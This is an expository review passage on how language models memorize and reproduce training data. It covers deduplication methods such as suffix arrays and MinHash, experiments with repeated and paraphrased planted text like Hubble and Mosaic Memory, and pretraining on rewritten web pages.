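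Models that can answer in both directions may have stored the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, which forces them to use the text on both sides of the gap. Models trained with two versions of this method answered reversed questions about invented celebrities with 45% and 86% accuracy. When the researchers never hid the name that a reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to zero. Inside the models, the two directions looked like separate entries, and a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of different facts. If rewriting works the same way, a developer who corrects an error in one direction may leave it in place in the other.

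At least one partial fix needs no reversed text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added seemingly empty sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with about a billion parameters that had learned who each wife's husband was could then name the wife when given the husband in up to 50% of cases, up from almost none. For a simplified one-layer model, they proved that training on the wife-to-husband facts alone gives every candidate wife the same score, while adding the identity sentences gives the right one a higher score. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

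### Writing out the inferences

Models reason better about text in the prompt than about text from training, so a developer can have a model reason about the training data in its prompt, then add its conclusions to the data before training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used one prompt to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and another to give a model the whole training set and ask what followed from each document combined with the rest. EntiGraph, a method for teaching models from a small collection of documents, similarly generates text about the links between the people and things in those documents.

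The model scored close to zero on reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities after ordinary fine-tuning, and almost perfectly after fine-tuning with the added inferences. The additions also helped with syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". They only made explicit what the original text already implied, so much of the improvement on reversals may be recall of a sentence that another model had written out.

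The gains were much smaller when the training data said only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to deduce everything else. But ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals when the facts formed a coherent system of 110 invented kinds of animals and objects. Other facts in such a system can help the model infer the answer. If the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can also use the fact about wings to infer that eagles are birds.

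Nobody can write out every inference in advance, and some simple ones are hard for a model to make from memory. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned a model that could recall almost everyone's birth month to say whether the month was an even number. It needed 10,000 people as examples to reach about 75% accuracy. They also gave each university major an arbitrary rank and asked the model which of two people had the higher-ranked major. After training on 50,000 people, it was right 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When it wrote down the two majors first, it was right 99.6% of the time. For such questions, letting the model write out its reasoning when it answers is more practical than rewriting the training data.

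### From invented people to real corpora

The control that makes these experiments informative also makes them unlike ordinary training. Allen-Zhu and Li drew almost every detail at random, so a person's birth city doesn't help predict their employer, and each question has a short answer that appears in the text. Their results provide little evidence about how a model learns why something happened, such as why the harbor board let Varga go.

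Paraphrasing experiments like those above have also mostly left out competing facts. A real Ilse Varga might share her name with a violinist, and websites might disagree about whether she was dismissed in 2009 or 2010. Without such conflicts, the experiments cannot show whether a model would favor five versions of a true account over fifty copies of a false one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) takes a step towards more realistic conditions with 1,000 invented people whose biographies contradict each other and 1,000 whose biographies do not.

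These experiments also differ from real pretraining in scale. At 73 tokens each, 100,000 biographies come to 7.3 million tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion. Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each person hundreds of times, but a real corpus may mention someone like Varga once. The Hubble project has since inserted paraphrased biographies into a much larger pretraining corpus. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented documents for 5% of their training text, and they leave open whether such documents would have a measurable effect at 0.0005%.

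## Pretraining with and without duplicates

Other experiments use ordinary web text instead of invented facts. Researchers remove the duplicates from a pretraining corpus, train one model on the original and another on the deduplicated version, and compare what the models repeat.

### Finding repeated text

A corpus of a billion pages contains about half a quintillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so developers use two main shortcuts.

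Exact-substring removal finds any long run of tokens that occurs more than once, even if the pages around it differ. A program joins all the documents into one sequence, lists every suffix (the text from some position to the end) and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The repeated string "ana" begins two neighboring entries. Two copies of a paragraph likewise produce suffixes that begin alike and sort next to each other, so one pass down the list finds them. To save memory, the program stores only the position where each suffix starts, in a list called a *suffix array*. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* to remove repeated runs of at least 50 tokens.

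One altered word can keep it from detecting a duplicate. In the Varga passage, changing a word near the middle leaves two matching runs of about thirty tokens, both too short to count.

The other method, *MinHash* with banding, looks for pages that are similar overall. It treats a page as the set of its runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. To estimate s with little computation, the program uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number from each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs. The two pages have the same minimum exactly when they share that run, which happens with probability s.

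The program repeats this with, for example, 200 hash functions and divides the 200 minima into b = 20 bands of r = 10. It treats two pages as likely duplicates if they agree on all ten minima in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, and fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

If s = 0.8, then s^10 is about 0.107, and the chance that all 20 bands fail is 0.893^20, or about 0.10, so the program catches the pair about 90% of the time. If s = 0.5, then s^10 is only about 0.001, and the program catches the pair about 2% of the time.

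The Varga passage has 51 words and so 47 five-word runs. Changing a word near the middle replaces five of them, which lowers the similarity to 42/52, or 0.81, and leaves a 92% chance of a match. Changing a second word some distance away lowers the similarity to 0.65 and the chance to 23%. On a longer page, changing one word would lower the similarity less. The paraphrase that begins "After nineteen years at Port Hallam's tide station" shares no five-word run with the original, so neither method would match the two.

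Using more hash functions makes the cutoff sharper but takes more computation. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, then checked the candidate pairs directly. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 on a much larger corpus. The formula gives these chances of catching a pair:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 10 | Penedo and colleagues: 14 bands of 8 | Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 |
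|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 92% | 99.5% |

Large-scale systems still worked this way in 2026. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists toolkits from IBM, Hugging Face, Alibaba and NVIDIA that use variations of MinHash with banding. On three million web pages, IBM's toolkit took two hours to find 92% of the near-duplicates that an exhaustive comparison found in five days. The paper's own system, which links similar documents in a searchable graph, found 94–97% as many near-duplicates as IBM's toolkit and was up to eight times as fast.

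Corpora also keep growing, so developers have to check new text against everything they already hold. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes how the AI company Zyphra does this. Its system keeps the bands of earlier documents in sorted files on disk and searches them whenever a new batch arrives. Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents.

How many duplicates a method finds also depends on how much text it searches at once. Developers often deduplicate each source separately, which leaves any copies that two sources share, as *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) points out. *DataComp-LM* (2024) examined a web corpus that had been deduplicated in 16 separate parts and found that running MinHash on the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of its documents.

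### Retraining without the duplicates

Lee and colleagues ran the founding experiment on C4, a cleaned collection of about 360 million web pages. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word blurb about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues used MinHash to identify 3% of the pages as near-duplicates, and the suffix array to find that 7% of all tokens were in repeated runs. They then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated runs.

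Lee and colleagues then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt, and measured the share of tokens that fell within runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. After one epoch of training, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original corpus, 0.19% for the one trained without near-duplicate pages, and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated runs. The models trained on deduplicated text were no worse at predicting ordinary unseen text, despite training on fewer tokens. Only one model of this size was trained on each version, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

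Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce a passage depending on how many times it occurs in their training data. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character passages from the training data appeared in it. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once, whereas it would have appeared ten times as often if models reproduced the frequencies in their data. They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained without repeated runs produced 68,090, about a twentieth as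 many.

Passages with many copies are often a different kind of text from those with few, so the steep curve does not isolate the effect of repetition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives an extreme example from T5, a family of models that learn by filling gaps in text. These models memorized passages with 138–158 copies more often than passages with 159–196 copies. Most of the passages in the first group were blank space, which is easy to predict.

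The same work tested Lee and colleagues' models by giving them the start of a passage. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without repeated runs of text had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. But deduplication gave no benefit for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that enough near-duplicates of these passages had escaped removal for the model to memorize them. Researchers have since planted passages in training data and measured how much near-duplicates add to memorization.

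Deduplication was common by 2022. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), every publicly known larger language model except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used it or came with too little information to tell whether it did. The report also argues that developers should deduplicate the training data for any model they deploy, even if the model performs no better, because it will leak less of its training text.

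### Text that survives deduplication

A model can sometimes recite a passage even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and tested them on the first 50 tokens of every document. Given the first 25 tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model completed the next 25 exactly for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch. Across model sizes, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

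Liu and colleagues then deleted any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, and the share fell to about 1%. The remaining sequences were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched for text similar to a random selection of the sequences that survived the weaker filters, and found near-duplicates every time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, found that the memorized text included many software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions.

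Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reconstruct a passage from damaged copies. They took recent texts, including a news article and a social media post, and created up to 2,000 versions of each by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word after fine-tuning on versions that kept only about half the original tokens. Each version had lost different tokens, so together they contained the whole text. This doesn't imply that a model could recover a passage from paraphrases, which change the words and their order.

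Some passages also appear to stay in memory after a single exposure. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied two models trained on deduplicated text, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They chose passages that appeared once, early in training, and excluded repetitive ones by dropping any that a compression program could shrink by more than a fifth. At various later points in training, they gave the models 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the passage's next 64 tokens.

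The models had not memorized most of these passages. Memories of the others did not fade steadily, and some that had seemed lost came back without another exposure. Duan and colleagues could also recover such "latent" memories by adding a little random noise to the model's parameters, trying 200 random changes for each passage and keeping the best result. The same procedure failed on passages that were not in the training data, so luck alone does not explain the recoveries. Generating 200 different continuations with the unchanged model did not recover the memories, so a developer who tests only a model's outputs could miss them.

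These findings may overstate how much a model learns from one exposure. Duan and colleagues excluded passages with a repeated run of 30 tokens or more, but shorter matches could remain. Two of their examples are an automatic reply from a chat channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims, and variations of both are common on the web. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such variations could have helped the models memorize these examples.

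### When deduplication lowers quality

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from 96 snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, which held 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Starting with the newest snapshot, they removed from each one any page that resembled one they had already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens. They had expected that removing more duplicates would produce a better corpus, but a model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens did little better on standard benchmarks than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

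To find out why, they looked at a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text to deduplication. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text within that snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining pages contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so deduplicating across snapshots deletes them from the older ones and leaves pages that nobody kept or copied.

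Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. But they measured benchmark scores, not how often the model copied text from its training data. Their preferred method can leave up to 96 copies of a page in the corpus, one per snapshot, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a model would be much more likely to reproduce such a page.

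Duplicates are easy to miss in small trials. In a simulation with 100 identical snapshots, Penedo and colleagues found almost no repeated documents in a sample of a billion tokens, but most documents occurred more than once in a sample of a trillion.

Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, now separate finding duplicates from deciding how often to repeat a page. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, finds clusters of duplicates across all the text in a language, keeps one document from each cluster, and records the cluster's size. It then uses these sizes to decide which documents to repeat. This improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

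### How much repetition a model tolerates

Repeating a whole corpus for several epochs does much less harm than repeating a small part of it many times. Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch helps nearly as much as fresh text. They also found that, for the same total number of repeats, models predicted unseen text less accurately when the repeats were concentrated on fewer documents, or when the model trained on one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a repeated subset does the most damage when it is small enough for a model to memorize but large enough to take up much of its capacity. Accidental duplicates are a concentrated form of repetition, so it makes sense to remove them first and then train on the cleaned corpus more than once.

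Larger models tolerate less repetition of the same corpus. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with runs on an equal amount of fresh text, and found that the loss of predictive accuracy grew almost in proportion to

z = (extra epochs) × (parameters) / (unique tokens)

For example, a model with 100 million parameters that makes four passes over a billion tokens has three extra epochs, so z = 0.3. With 300 million parameters, z would be 0.9 and the penalty for repetition would be slightly more than three times as high. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

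Other set-ups have produced very different limits. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 146 million parameters did best after 59 epochs on 100 million tokens, whether or not the researchers had first deduplicated the text. The paper also proposed a formula in which repeated text gradually loses value but never does harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), however, too many epochs worsened the predictions of models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison did worse than a single epoch on the same text. Later work has compared extra epochs with training on paraphrases.

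These studies measure prediction rather than copying. In Kandpal and colleagues' smallest model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the model reproduced training passages, regardless of how many copies of a passage the data contained. The increase was smaller in Lee and colleagues' two deduplicated models, where a second epoch raised the share of generated text copied from the training data from 0.19% to 0.26% and from 0.14% to 0.17%. In their model trained on the original C4, that share fell from 1.9% to 1.6%. The effect of a second epoch on verbatim memorization is therefore much less certain than its benefit for prediction.

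### Changes that come with deduplication

Deduplication also makes a corpus smaller and changes its mix of text. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates. Removing it gives ordinary prose a larger share of the corpus, so a model may copy less partly because it has learned to write fewer advertisements. Lee and colleagues trained each model for about two epochs on its own version of C4, so the amount of training differed too.

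Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested how much two model families had memorized of passages from the Pile, a large public corpus. The GPT-Neo models were trained on the Pile, and the OPT models on a deduplicated corpus that only partly overlapped with it. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorized a smaller share of the passages than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was careful data preparation or the different mix of text.

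These experiments also do not test the effect on factual recall. If deduplication leaves one of two hundred copies of the Varga passage, a model trains on the account of her dismissal once per epoch instead of two hundred times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored fewer facts when each appeared less often, so deduplication could weaken recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions from memory may require memorization, and that removing repeated text could strip passages of their attribution, but they did not study either problem.

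To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to keep the rest of the corpus the same and choose at random which passages appear once and which appear many times. They can do this by inserting the passages into the corpus themselves.

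## Passages and paraphrases planted in pretraining data

When researchers plant a random number of copies of each passage in a corpus, the number of copies no longer depends on the kind of text. If a model then reproduces the passages with 256 copies more often than those with one, the extra copies caused the difference.

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and one on a version with planted text. They planted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions. Each item appeared 0 to 256 times, always whole and between two other documents. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the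 larger one, too little to affect the models' general ability. They also deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted text, to keep the repetition counts accurate.

Random assignment works only if the planted items are independent of each other. One of the benchmarks, ELLie, contains groups of questions that share a first sentence, and some questions in a group were randomly assigned to be repeated while others were left out. Models trained on the planted corpus then answered more than half of the left-out questions correctly, while ordinary models scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie could not be used to study the effect of repetition.

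### Copies, corpus size and timing

The most sensitive test in Hubble compares how well a model predicts planted text and similar text that it never trained on. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted item is the more predictable of the two. A score of 0.5 means that the model shows no sign of memory, and 1 means that planted items always stand out. These are the scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

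| Copies | Obscure books, 1B model | Obscure books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no effect. The larger model reached a score similar to the smaller one's with roughly a quarter as many copies.

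Models need more copies of a passage to recite it than to predict it better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after four copies, but verbatim recall began to rise only at 16. Four copies were also enough for models to retain specific wording. Wei and colleagues planted a randomly chosen sentence from each pair of paraphrases, and the models then preferred the planted version more often than chance.

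The same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. On nearly every test, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the planted text less well than models trained on 100 billion. Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared. When the researchers planted text only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized it. Planting it only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run.

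Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus and to place it early in training. Dilution helps only if the number of copies stays the same, but a larger web crawl will usually collect more copies of a popular page. Placing sensitive text early requires developers to know which text is sensitive. The timing result also suggests that text added in midtraining, near the end of next-token training, is more likely to be memorized.

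### Forgetting between exposures

Gradual forgetting could explain the effects of both corpus size and timing. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and added invented passages, such as an account of a government on Mars. Each model saw a passage once, ten times verbatim, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. The researchers tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases in an original sentence, in a paraphrase of it, and in a new sentence that combined facts from several parts of the passage.

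Each exposure raised these probabilities, which then fell until the next one. Identical copies raised them more than paraphrases did, even when the test sentence was itself a paraphrase. But the models forgot identical copies faster. About a thousand steps after the last exposure, the gains from copies and paraphrases were similar.

Forgetting followed a simple rule. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak,

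share of the gain lost ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

so a model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger constant a means faster forgetting. For the original sentences, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 170 billion tokens, a was 0.26 after identical copies and 0.20 after paraphrases. After 1.5 trillion tokens, the difference had shrunk to 0.20 against 0.18, and for sentences that combined facts, the model forgot faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after identical copies (0.16). The advantage of paraphrasing is therefore modest and not entirely consistent in this experiment, which stopped at ten exposures.

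The rule implies a longest useful gap between exposures, which Chang and colleagues call the *learnability threshold*. If a model loses the whole gain from one mention of a fact before it reaches the next, the gains cannot add up, however long training lasts. The threshold's exact value is uncertain because the researchers estimated it by extending the fitted curves. Such a threshold would still explain the Hubble results, since the same copies are five times as far apart in a corpus five times as large, and a model that trains on them only in the first quarter of training has the remaining three quarters to forget them. It also suggests another reason rewriting may help a model learn rare facts. Twenty paraphrases of the Varga passage, spread through a corpus, would shorten the gaps between mentions of her dismissal.

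### Paraphrased biographies

To compare paraphrases with exact copies in full pretraining, Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the 100-billion-token corpus. This time, GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each planted copy of an invented person's biography differently, so a biography planted 64 times appeared in 64 wordings. A program checked that every paraphrase kept all the personal details, including the person's birthplace, university, email address and a long ID number. The researchers paraphrased questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, in the same way and left the other planted text unchanged.

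They then tried to extract the personal details. In the easiest test, the model received a biography in its original wording with one detail missing and had to pick that detail from a list, usually of ten candidates. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time. The one trained on paraphrases was still right 89% of the time, even though it had not trained on the original wording.

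The hardest test gave only a name, as in "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". Here the larger model trained on paraphrases did better than its counterpart trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many copies. This fits the earlier biography experiments with small models, in which varied wording tied facts to a name instead of to the sentences before them. In another Hubble result that supports this explanation, models trained on exact copies and given only a name and nationality were usually less accurate about details later in the biography, except for email addresses and ID numbers.

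The advantage from a name alone depends on the size of the model and the type of test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details when it had to write them instead of choosing from a list. The result for the larger model comes from a single training run. Even so, the 89% figure is enough to show that paraphrasing does not make personal facts safe, as one would expect from the group privacy argument.

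### Paraphrased exam questions

The MMLU result seems to show the opposite. Both paraphrase-trained models scored at chance on the original questions, although they had trained on reworded versions with the answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small number of test questions in pretraining is not enough for a model to learn the task, so it memorizes only the text. Results from WinoGrande, a benchmark about what a word in a sentence refers to, support this. The researchers planted some of its questions as multiple choice and others as complete sentences. Models did worse when tested on planted questions in the other format than on entirely new questions.

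The two tests also required different kinds of answer. In the biography test, the answer was a city, date or other detail that appeared in every paraphrase alongside the same name. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the candidate details. In the MMLU test, the model had to give the letter of the right option. The letter is meaningful only with its question and options, so to benefit from a paraphrase, the model had to match the original question to the reworded one and then connect the answer to the right letter.

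Without planted text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so models of this size and training length had barely learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The same model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%, but Wei and colleagues did not train a paraphrase model on the larger corpus. The paraphrase models may have stored some of the answers without being able to choose the matching letters. Their chance-level scores are therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing keeps leaked questions from inflating benchmark results. A better test would use a model that can already answer multiple-choice questions, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answers written out in words.

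### How much an edited copy counts

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) studies copies that are edited but not fully paraphrased. The researchers became interested in these through copyright traps, which are distinctive sequences that authors hide in their work to check later whether a model trained on it. A trap must be repeated many times to work, but deduplication removes exact copies. The researchers therefore planted ten versions of a 100-token sequence with some tokens changed in each. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as in the table above, a model's memory of the original sequence scored 0.59 after one exact copy and 0.90 after ten. It scored 0.87 when they replaced four tokens in each edited version, and 0.68 when they replaced 32.

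In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) turned this into a general measure. They generated 200 sequences and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to plant it, together with nine edited versions, in a collection of public-domain books. They trained existing models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on the books. For comparison, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies. If the nine edited versions improve memory of the original as much as six exact copies would, each edited version counts as two thirds of a copy.

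The results depended on the type of edit:

| Change to each 100-token version | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
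| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Lightly edited copies count for up to about 0.8 of an exact copy, but paraphrases count for much less. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones badly damages the meaning, yet the resulting copies still counted for 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any paraphrase. The models seem to have memorized shared runs of tokens more than shared meaning. The differences among the paraphrases fit this explanation, because GPT-4o's kept an average of 29 of the original's four-token runs, Mistral's about 16 and Llama's about 8. Imperial College London's summary of the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), misleadingly groups "modified or reworded" text together as contributing nearly as much as exact copies.

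These findings are compatible with the Hubble biography results because Shilov and colleagues measured memory of the original wording, which a thorough paraphrase mostly prevents, while Wei and colleagues measured recall of the facts, which every paraphrase repeated. A developer who wants to reduce verbatim memorization should check how many short runs of tokens the rewritten text shares with its source, since a model that makes only light edits may keep most of them.

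Near-duplicates are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues studied sequences with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. Extrapolating from 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had another 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits. Removing every version that shared a run of 50 tokens with the sequence would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. These estimates support the suspicion that near-duplicates explain why deduplication did not help with the most heavily repeated passages in C4.

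These researchers briefly trained finished models on 8.8 million tokens of books, so the values they measured may not carry over exactly to pretraining. They also acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

### Changing the order or position of a passage

Developers can also vary a passage without changing its words. In *fill-in-the-middle* training, which is common for models that complete code, a program cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle part to the end, adding markers where each part begins. The model learns to write the middle from the text on both sides.

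von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens that included the same book excerpts, each repeated between 1 and 128 times. One model trained on the excerpts in their normal order. The other trained on rearranged versions, with new cutting points for each repetition. The two did almost equally well on ordinary benchmarks.

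To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model 100 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a span as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 spans, 3,279 were extractable from the model trained on normal text and 2,230 from the model trained on rearranged text. As repetitions increased, extraction rose and then began to level off with normal text, but rose roughly in a straight line with rearranged text. At 128 repetitions, the model trained on rearranged text had more extractable spans. For longer spans, this reversal took more repetitions, probably because the model trained on normal text was always trained on the passage in one order and so assigned very high probability to long continuations.

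A passage's position in the training text can matter even more. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) planted book excerpts that filled the model's 8,192-token context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. An 8-billion-parameter model trained 128 times on each excerpt in a group of 500. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, it could recite the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started slightly later in the excerpt. The models seemed to depend on the start of the window as a cue.

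Xu and colleagues then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text, so that the repeated part began in the middle of the window. They measured the overlap between the model's output and the true continuation as the longest series of tokens that both contained in the same order, divided by the length of the continuation. After 128 repetitions, the overlap was 0.97 with the original placement and 0.18 with the new one, about the same as between unrelated texts.

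The model still memorized much of the moved text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity on a passage (the effective number of equally likely tokens at each step) fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, although the model's generated text showed no sign of the passage. Xu and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so repeated sampling with some randomness might recover more. It is also unclear how far the protection depends on their set-up. Wei and colleagues inserted passages at random points between documents, in windows of 2,048 tokens, and their models still learned to reproduce heavily repeated ones.

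### Memory that the tests miss

Small changes in a test can reveal information that a model had seemed not to have. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs in which people with invented usernames talked about their lives. When given a username and asked to choose the matching description from ten, the models scored close to chance. But when the 8-billion-parameter model was given a description and asked for the username, it was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies. Models could also give a person's ID number when prompted with the rest of the biography, but produced a generic sentence when given only the name. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds. A low score on one test after paraphrasing cannot establish that the model has not retained the information.

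The planted-text models also differ from the assistants people use. They have at most 8 billion parameters, and Hubble's larger corpus is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. Released models are often much larger, which increases memorization, and train on much more text, which dilutes each passage, so the net effect is unclear from these experiments. The researchers also tested their models without the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Such training might stop a model from reciting a passage, or teach it to answer questions about facts it had stored but could not express.

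## Pretraining on rewritten web text

The paraphrased biographies in Hubble made up less than a thousandth of the corpus. Other researchers rewrite billions of tokens of ordinary web pages, and the rewritten text can make up a third or more of a student model's training data. They usually do this because good text is scarce, and paraphrasing lets a developer train on a page again without repeating it word for word. They test how well the student predicts unseen text and answers benchmark questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about factual recall.

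### From web page to training text

The usual method comes from WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They started with C4, the web collection that Lee and colleagues had deduplicated, and limited each piece of text to 300 tokens because rewriting models tended to lose information from longer ones. A rewriting model, usually Mistral 7B, then restated each piece in words a toddler would understand, in the style of Wikipedia, in terse and abstruse language, or as questions and answers. In the question-and-answer style, the Varga passage might begin, "How long did Ilse Varga run the tide station at Port Hallam? Nineteen years." They mixed rewritten and original text in equal parts so that the student would also learn to handle the typos and odd formatting of real pages.

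Later pipelines handle long pages and errors more carefully. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, describes a pipeline that splits a long document into pieces, rewrites them in order with the preceding text as context, and joins the results. The pipeline then compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. *RePro* (2025) trains the rewriting model itself, with rewards for both faithfulness and quality; a reward for faithfulness alone would have taught the model to copy the page.

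Maini and colleagues trained students with 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. Students trained only on C4 averaged 47.4% on eight general benchmarks when the dataset had 85 billion tokens and 47.3% when it had 170 billion. A student trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and the same amount of rewritten text averaged 49.4%, so in this test adding rewritten text helped more than adding the same amount of C4. Crude changes such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting random words worked much less well than rephrasing.

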